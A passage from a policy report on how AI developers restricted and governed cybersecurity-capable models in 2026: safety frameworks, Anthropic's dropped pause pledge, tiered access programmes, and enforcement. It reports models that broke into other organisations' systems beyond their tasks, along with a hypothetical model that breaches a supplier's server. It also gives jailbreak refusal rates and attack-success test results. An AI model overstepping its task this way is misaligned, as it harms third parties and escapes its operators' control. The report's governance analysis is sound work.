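| Probe a neighbouring utility's login page to see whether it has fixed the same flaw | Depends on the reader | Allowed | Refused |
| Attack the supplier's maintenance server, under a contract that permits "audits" | Depends on the reader | Allowed | Waits for the safety officer |

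The vague draft settles only one request, because a well-meaning engineer could call all five defensive. The over-narrow draft settles all five, but it permits attacks on two other organisations because its drafter thought only about pumps and overlooked everything else on a network.

The workable draft prohibits probing the neighbouring utility even though the engineer means well, but she can telephone the neighbour instead. For the maintenance server, the safety officer would ask the supplier whether "audits" include attacks. Because the draft refers to machines, nobody has to decide whether licensed software is a utility's "own", although the organisers should check that the supplier's licence allows such tests. If the model breaks into the supplier's server to fetch a password during an ordinary scan, that breaches the limit even though nobody requested it.

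Under this draft, a utility that installs a new controller in week five can't test it until someone updates the list, and a separate clause still has to cover who may receive a working exploit. The draft may also contain ambiguities that its drafters can't see, because they know what they meant. To find some of these before the trial, they could ask engineers at several utilities to decide separately whether the clause allows each of a dozen invented requests, and then rewrite it wherever the answers differ.

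## What do developers' safety frameworks settle in advance?

The developer in the water trial would already have a safety framework, which is its published policy on which abilities make a model dangerous and how it will respond to them. Developers mostly use these frameworks to settle which dangers count and, less precisely, when a model has become dangerous. They leave much of the rest to their own judgement at the time, so the trial's organisers would still have rules to write.

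### From a danger to a safeguard

A framework works in four steps, as Meta's approach to biological weapons shows. The company first names a danger, in this case small groups with low or moderate skills who learn enough science to carry out complex biological work. It then sets a capability threshold. Meta rates a model "high" risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor in the outcome.

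Next, testers look for the ability, typically in a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals may hide it. Finally, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Meta will release a model rated "high" only after checking that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For example, it would be enough for the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in a test, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. A model could pass while giving unsafe answers up to 60% of the time when testers use those tricks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier deployments.

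Few developers publish numbers like these. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it switched to requiring a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it cannot yet be highly specific about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, because Anthropic will supply its content later.

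### What companies promised in Seoul

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies adopted the idea by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This commitment resembles a red line in the strict sense, except that each company could decide for itself what was intolerable.

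Four more companies signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published a policy by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. That leaves two of the twenty signatories unaccounted for. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published anything.

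Some companies published policies that did not keep the central promise. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. The policy from Cohere, a Canadian developer, included neither.

### Four frameworks compared

OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, it would give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm with no ready precedent. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a known one from start to finish without human help. OpenAI requires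 safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Google DeepMind uses a broader term, "Critical Capability Level," for any level of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its levels cover misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

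| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2, according to METR | Google DeepMind, version 3.0, according to METR | Meta, version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a general release | Protections against help with chemical and biological weapons; a published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from a High or Critical model | Mitigations for a model at a Critical Capability Level | Validated safeguards for a "high" or "critical" model; a public report |
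| Before a limited release | The same protections, but trusted users may be exempt from blocking classifiers | The definitions of High and Critical make no exception for small releases | The definition of a level makes no exception for small releases | The same safeguards, tested for the planned deployment; no public report required |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company; its Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios behind each threshold | The company, under its own oversight arrangements | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
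| Who may amend the framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company, under its update policy | The company, under its update policy | The company, with confirmation from the same two officers |
| Must changes be public? | Yes, by the day they take effect, with a log of differences | California law requires the company to publish its framework | California law requires the company to publish its framework | Yes, with a justification and a change log |

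The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised their frameworks since METR compared them.

Companies wrote these policies mainly for general releases, so their reporting rules may not cover a limited pilot. Meta promises a public report when it releases a model widely, and says the report will include what it learned from earlier deployments. If a pilot never leads to a wider release, Meta may never have to report on it. Anthropic's policy requires reports on models that it has "publicly deployed" and on some that it uses internally. The policy doesn't define "publicly deployed", and a release to 30 water utilities doesn't clearly fit either description. Anthropic did publish a safety document for Mythos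 Preview, but participants in a future pilot could not be sure of getting one.

The clearest rule for trusted users dates from 2024, when Anthropic decided that systems open to everyone must withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards, while releases to "sufficiently trusted" users would instead need access controls and monitoring. The company planned to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, according to its public version log (Anthropic, 2026). Vetting would compensate for weaker safeguards, but the policy contains very little detail about how to vet partners.

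Anthropic's thresholds also leave out hacking, the main danger in the water trial. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. A model could be capable of breaking into every water company in the country without crossing any of these thresholds. This helps explain why Anthropic's framework did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all include cybersecurity in their frameworks, so which framework applies to a trial depends a great deal on whose model the utilities choose.

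All four companies can amend their own frameworks. Anthropic had five versions in force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A twelve-week trial that began on 1 April would have run through three amendments, none of which required the participants' consent or advance notice to them. Many of these changes were minor, and one strengthened outside oversight by letting the Trust request external reviews. A less reassuring change came in 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and extended the interval to six months. The company said that the short interval had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same explanation.

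California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law may give companies a reason to write vaguely, because vague promises are harder to violate.

### Dangerous abilities and forbidden purposes

Developers set out what customers may not do in usage policies rather than in these frameworks, and those policies forbid purposes regardless of how capable the model is. Anthropic's latest usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), its prohibitions include weapons development, election interference, unauthorised surveillance, and sustained and needless cruelty towards the company's models. Anthropic will enforce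 the last of these mainly by letting Claude end the conversation.

A developer's usage policy and safety framework can each miss something the other covers. A police force could build profiles of everyone at a march with a fairly weak model that crosses no capability threshold, so only the usage policy would forbid it. A usage policy can forbid biological weapons without requiring the developer to find out whether its model could help someone make one, which the framework does require. The two overlap in Anthropic's recommendation that developers quickly detect and act on violations of their usage policies, as one way to show that a dangerous model is safe enough to release.

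For the water trial, the usage policy is more useful than Anthropic's framework, since the framework has no threshold for hacking. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that the new policy requires a qualified person to observe autonomous physical actions and stop them if necessary. This would matter if anyone connected the model to a pump, but the organisers want to forbid the model from touching a running pump at all. They also need rules about signed lists of machines and who may receive an exploit. A policy for all of a developer's customers can't include those details, so the organisers still have to write them.

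### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The largest recent change to any of the four frameworks concerned what a developer does when its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep the risks acceptable.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that this pledge had always had an exception. The first version, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to do so whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the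 US government for regulating the risk. The exception was in a footnote. Many readers seem to have thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its current protections against help with biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to prevent a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic had previously promised some of these measures itself, subject to the exception, but it no longer commits to carrying them out alone.

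Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers showed restraint, but a developer that did so alone would lose out. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

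Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Judging by the company's own log, this appears to have been a real problem. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was one of its thresholds. But it said that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company published a risk report on the model anyway, but version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Someone who distrusts Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it raised a threshold it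 was about to reach.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both promises apply only once it has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that is dramatically speeding up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that motivated the rewrite. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

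It is unclear whether these promises already apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but this AI-written news summary in Swedish is too indirect to settle the question.

Anthropic offered more transparency in place of the pledge. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which must explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According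 to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

The critics' most basic complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported that in October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin cited the rewrite of the policy in a longer list of complaints. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework that placed no binding requirements on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including the delay of Mythos.

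Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and that a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but justified a release would not cause the same alarm. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as requiring the board's approval before it deployed very capable models. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they concluded that honesty about this was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

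But they worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. Six weeks after version 3.0, Meta changed its instruction for "critical" models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The timing doesn't show that Meta was following Anthropic. The change was also only partly a retreat, because Meta still says it will continue development only if the risks are within acceptable levels, and it added public reports on its models. It also made the "high" and "critical" ratings easier to trigger. A model now only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than "uniquely enable" one.

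Both sides can cite a delay that Anthropic announced later in 2026. At the end of November, Amodei said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic evidently can wait without a pledge that forces it to, but nobody outside the company could have required the delay, or could object if the next one were shorter. Amodei wrote in the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The old pledge was an attempt to require this of Anthropic, and Amodei now wants legislation to require it of every developer.

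### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

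| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

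The bottom row shows that a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where companies could improve by assigning responsibilities clearly, which requires no scientific breakthrough. Most of the frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, although the Seoul signatories had promised to do roughly that.

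Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and a company could ignore an excellent framework. The ranking depends on the method too. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall with 24%.

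They have revised their text since February 2026 to mention Anthropic's version 3.0, but the scores still apply to the previous version and to Meta's old framework. It is hard to predict how the new frameworks would score. Anthropic would probably lose points for dropping a firm commitment and gain some for its risk reports, while Meta should do better on governance now that it names the officers who decide.

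## What was forbidden in the restricted model releases of 2026?

Since Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for hacking, the company had to write separate rules for the organisations that got Mythos Preview. In April it announced little more than what the access was for, but by December it had published a detailed scheme with three levels of access. OpenAI and Google also restricted their strongest hacking tools, although outsiders could learn more about who got access than about what those users were forbidden to do.

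### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began in early April to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their usage and promised to share what it learned with the industry.

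Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from over 15 countries on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its existing partners and the US government, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new members, but sources told CyberScoop that two were Netskope and Rubrik (*Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also got access.

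Anthropic described the partners' task as "defensive security work", the same phrase as in the vague draft for the water trial. Anthropic understood the phrase broadly. In June it counted penetration testing, which means simulating an attack to find ways to break in, among the defensive tasks that suited models like Mythos Preview. An engineer who took "defensive" to exclude attacks would have been stricter than Anthropic intended. Since the classifiers didn't block anything, the limit depended on how each partner interpreted the phrase and on any further terms in its contract.

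The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to an Anthropic count reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The count came from only 33 reports, so the real number is probably higher. Flaws remain dangerous until someone repairs them, but fewer than half of the organisations disclosed how many they had repaired. In October, when Anthropic introduced a programme for defenders of critical infrastructure, which it called its "Cyber Mission" (Anthropic, 2026), it wrote that its project with the partners had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

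When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said that it didn't have safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched a week later. Anthropic had made the safeguards strong by making them imprecise, so they also blocked a lot of harmless security work.

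### Forbidden to everyone, or only to strangers

When it restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, Anthropic explained how its classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity. There are four categories:

- Prohibited uses include ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and moving stolen data out of its owner's control.
- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, writing exploits, and testing industrial control systems.
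- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign work includes fixing known flaws, reading logs, and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic meant the classifiers to block everything in the first two categories and a large part of the third. The harmless requests it blocks as a precaution form what it calls a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

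Anthropic prohibits uses that it thinks help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of the same techniques, such as ways of hiding from antivirus software. This is essentially the earlier calculation about when a ban is better than case-by-case review, applied to whole categories. The resulting prohibitions aren't red lines in the strict sense, and Anthropic says it may add or remove some.

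Whether high-risk dual-use work is acceptable depends on who is asking and who authorised it, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the request. Anthropic therefore let security professionals apply for an exemption. Under its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, verified users could get the blocks on dual-use work lifted, but not those on prohibited uses. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton described applying after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, blocked his request. A few days later, Anthropic approved him for dual-use work but warned him that he still couldn't write ransomware.

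Anthropic wanted one of its limits on Fable 5 to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. If a competitor releases a model that finds a certain type of flaw, Anthropic has a reason to let Fable 5 find it too, so the limit can loosen without any change to its wording. This is partly sensible, since a block achieves little if attackers can use another model, but defenders will have trouble predicting what the limit covers next month.

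In August Anthropic tried another approach, letting people use the results of a powerful model without instructing it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a fixed type of output, such as a suggested repair. Users of these products cannot ask for an exploit. This avoids most arguments about intent, but it only works for tasks that someone has already built a product for. The model could still exceed its task, and Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to catch this.

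### Three levels of access

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older scheme for verified security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the merged programme, which has three tiers. It is a trusted access programme, whereas Glasswing was a trial. All three tiers include the company's strongest models but have different safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, gave these terms in early December:

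| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, assessing and validating flaws | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is attack | Organisations that have authority to test such systems and can show that Red Team Access is not enough |
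| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A "red team" is a group that attacks its own organisation, or a client's, to expose weaknesses. An in-house red team must provide evidence of its expertise and confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Applicants for the upper two tiers must also attest to background checks and controls on their devices and networks. All members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse.

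Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last rule is easy to apply, but it will catch only attackers who reveal their intent.

This list is much shorter than the prohibited category for Fable 5, and Anthropic doesn't present it as complete. The Fable 5 category included malware development and techniques for evading detection, which this list doesn't name. Red Team Access explicitly permits developing offensive tools. A red team can't tell from the two lists whether it may build a program that hides from antivirus software, as real attackers do. Anthropic may have narrowed the prohibited category for verified users or just written a shorter summary.

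A use can also be banned without being automatically blocked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that the classifiers still block Red Team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks of the three tiers. Its members must not cause physical damage either, but they rely more on their own discipline to avoid it.

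The US government helps Anthropic review every new application for Specialized Access. Anthropic calls this a collaboration but does not say what the government looks for or whether it can veto an applicant. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into this tier without reapproving them for the models they already used, so a hospital or software company from the June expansion did not have to justify its access to those models as a new applicant now must. Anthropic had already screened these organisations, but for a project whose stated purpose was defence.

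The October version of *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons for refusing applicants, including the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and Anthropic's greater caution towards companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By December the page no longer included these reasons, but it said Anthropic could narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it saw activity that violated its policies. A rejected security firm may lose business to a competitor that was accepted, which is why Axios described the AI companies as a new centre of power in the industry.

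By then Anthropic had widened the programme slightly. It had added a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and begun accepting applications from companies that wanted to sell defensive products built on Claude, as long as customers could neither direct the model nor see its raw output. But it had also announced stricter login requirements for Defense Access from 15 December.

### One exploit, four answers

Suppose an engineer reads about a new flaw in the software on her company's web server. She wants Claude to validate an exploit for it, which means confirming that the attack works on that server.

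Without special access, she may be blocked even though her company owns the server. Anthropic cites exploit validation as an example of work its classifiers may interrupt for ordinary users. She can still ask Claude to help her install a fix, if one exists.

A user with Defense Access should usually get help validating a flaw, because the tier covers that work. It doesn't cover exploit development, which belongs to the Red Team tier. If somebody has already published an exploit, the user can probably test it. If nobody has, validating the flaw may require writing one, and it's unclear from the description of the tiers whether Defense Access allows that. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers sometimes block permitted work.

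With Red Team Access, a user can have Claude write an exploit and run it if someone with authority over the target server has approved the test first. Individuals can't apply for this tier on their own. Their company has to qualify, and they have to belong to the team named in its application.

Specialized Access adds nothing for an ordinary web server. It would matter if the server controlled part of a power grid, since a mistake there could cut off electricity to people who don't know about the test.

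If a flaw lets an attacker crash a server, the obvious way to validate it is to crash the server, which is a denial-of-service attack. Anthropic forbids these attacks in every tier and publishes no exception for people who attack their own equipment. It probably doesn't mean to stop an engineer from crashing a spare machine, but she would have to ask Anthropic whether this is allowed.

The 30 water utilities would face a similar problem. Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for the top tier. The workable clause for their trial goes beyond Defense Access because it lets the model write an exploit and run it on an isolated test controller. It is also unclear whether that controller counts as critical infrastructure or only resembles it.

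### What Anthropic's test shows

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model tried each challenge five times under each setting. Help Net Security reported the results, which add up to 50 trials per setting:

| Setting | Blocked | Succeeded | Failed for other reasons |
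|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 16 |

Without special access, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they sometimes intervened later in the operation.

The Red Team result is the most informative. With Red Team Access, the model succeeded in 68% of trials. ETV Bharat reported a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access. (67.6% can't be a whole number of successes out of 50, so the comparison probably rests on a different number of attempts.) Red Team Access therefore offers almost no technical protection against operations like these. If a criminal gets an approved account, the classifiers will still block a few kinds of activity, but nothing else.

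That may be acceptable, because a tier that blocked such operations would be useless to an authorised red team. But the tier's safety then depends on vetting, account security and monitoring, none of which the test examined. The test also provides no evidence that the remaining blocks on ransomware work, since it triggered none of them.

The four successes under Defense Access are a little worrying because this tier isn't supposed to permit complete attacks and is open to individuals, with a target of two days for a decision. The attempts were almost certainly not independent, since each challenge was tried five times and a single easy one could account for all four successes. If each attempt did have an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about four times in five, though in practice being blocked repeatedly might attract attention.

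The test is even less informative about honest users. All ten challenges were multistage operations, so a block under Defense Access was usually the right outcome. The figures don't show how often the classifiers would interrupt permitted work such as malware analysis, or how well the safeguards would resist someone who spent weeks disguising an attack as routine maintenance. ETV Bharat reported that the results made Anthropic confident it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results do show that the settings differ roughly as Anthropic intended, but whether sharing is safe also depends on who gets which setting.

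### OpenAI and the restricted part of Astra

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic, announcing a pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks on their security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers and offered the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained specifically for security work. OpenAI said in a separate announcement that it had also given this model to the American and British government institutes that test AI, so that they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

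By August many defenders were complaining that AI models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber and split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI has trained separate permissive models for approved users, while Anthropic mostly gives them the same models with different safeguards.

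Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, was the first that the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this meant that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released it broadly anyway but restricted what it would do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, and that trusted Daybreak users would get more advanced functions later. The limited pilot was therefore a small part of a general release to millions of people, with a small group of testers trying the model's most dangerous skills.

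This arrangement relies much more on the safeguards than Glasswing did, because OpenAI can't vet the general public. The news article *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59% of the same requests. But Astra is also much better at hacking, so each request that gets through may do more damage. OpenAI added monitoring and limits on higher-risk accounts, presumably to avoid relying on refusals alone.

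### Google's two pilots

In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "limited-access pilot program" for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could use it, through a Google security tool called CodeMender. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its criteria for choosing partners or a date for a general release.

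Google was more specific about its Fairwind Program. The program gives selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners access to advanced Gemini models, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists permitted uses instead of prohibited ones. Participants may run authorised threat simulations, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, for defensive or academic purposes. Only internal security teams may use the model, and their organisations must track who does. A list of permitted tasks is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones, because anything the drafter overlooked stays forbidden. Google weakened this advantage by introducing its list with the word "including", which leaves room for other tasks.

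Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model at the time, followed on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold it from the public for now. That restriction did not set rules for what people with access could do with Argon. Google wrote Fairwind's rules for a cybersecurity programme, so although they are an obvious starting point for Argon's, they may not cover the other harms a general-purpose model could cause.

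### What outsiders could find out

The six schemes differ in how much outsiders could learn about their limits. Participants may also have signed contracts with further terms, so the last column lists what they could know that the public could not.

| Scheme, and date of the terms | Publicly stated limits | Left to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, June | Defensive security work only; members must meet security requirements | What the security requirements were; who most of the new members were |
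| Cyber Verification Program, December | Permitted work in each tier; activities forbidden in all of them; detailed security controls | How the US government assesses applicants to the top tier; how Anthropic settles borderline requests |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, from August | Users must own a system or have permission to test it; no reselling of access | Any additional terms for individual organisations |
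| Astra's advanced cyber functions, September | No exploit creation for ordinary users | Any special rules for the first testers |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Permitted tasks; which teams may use the model; login and tracking rules | Any further tasks that Google allows |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | No access for the general public | Any special rules for the first users |

Developers have a decent reason to keep some details private. If Anthropic published exactly which requests its classifiers let through, attackers would word theirs to match. This justifies secrecy about how a safeguard works. It is a much weaker reason to conceal what a participant has promised not to do, because publishing a rule, such as one against touching a running pump, doesn't make it easier to break.

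Secrecy about members is harder to judge. A public list would show attackers which companies had powerful hacking tools and perhaps a backlog of unrepaired flaws. But when water companies joined Glasswing in June, their customers couldn't find out from Anthropic whether their supplier was among them, so they couldn't ask the supplier what the model was allowed to do.

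## How is a breach noticed, and what follows?

Customers who can't find out whether their water supplier uses a model can't report its misuse. Someone who can see the logs has to notice a breach. In a restricted release, that is the developer, the participant's own security staff, or both. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic handed much of this work to its customers after a dispute about who may keep the records. In the same months, several models went beyond the tasks their developers had set and broke into other organisations' systems without any user asking them to.

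### From a request to a sanction

Enforcement begins with an identity check before the first request, which links each account to someone the developer can contact or block. An individual who applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

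Once the account is open, classifiers check each request and block or flag suspicious ones. Other software searches stored records for patterns that no single request would reveal. A person then reviews the flagged material and decides whether anyone broke a limit. If so, the developer can warn the participant or suspend or end its access.

Software can enforce a few limits without human judgement. If an organisation in one of the programme's upper two tiers exceeds its maximum number of users, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number is back within the limit. This works because software can count users reliably, though it can't reliably tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

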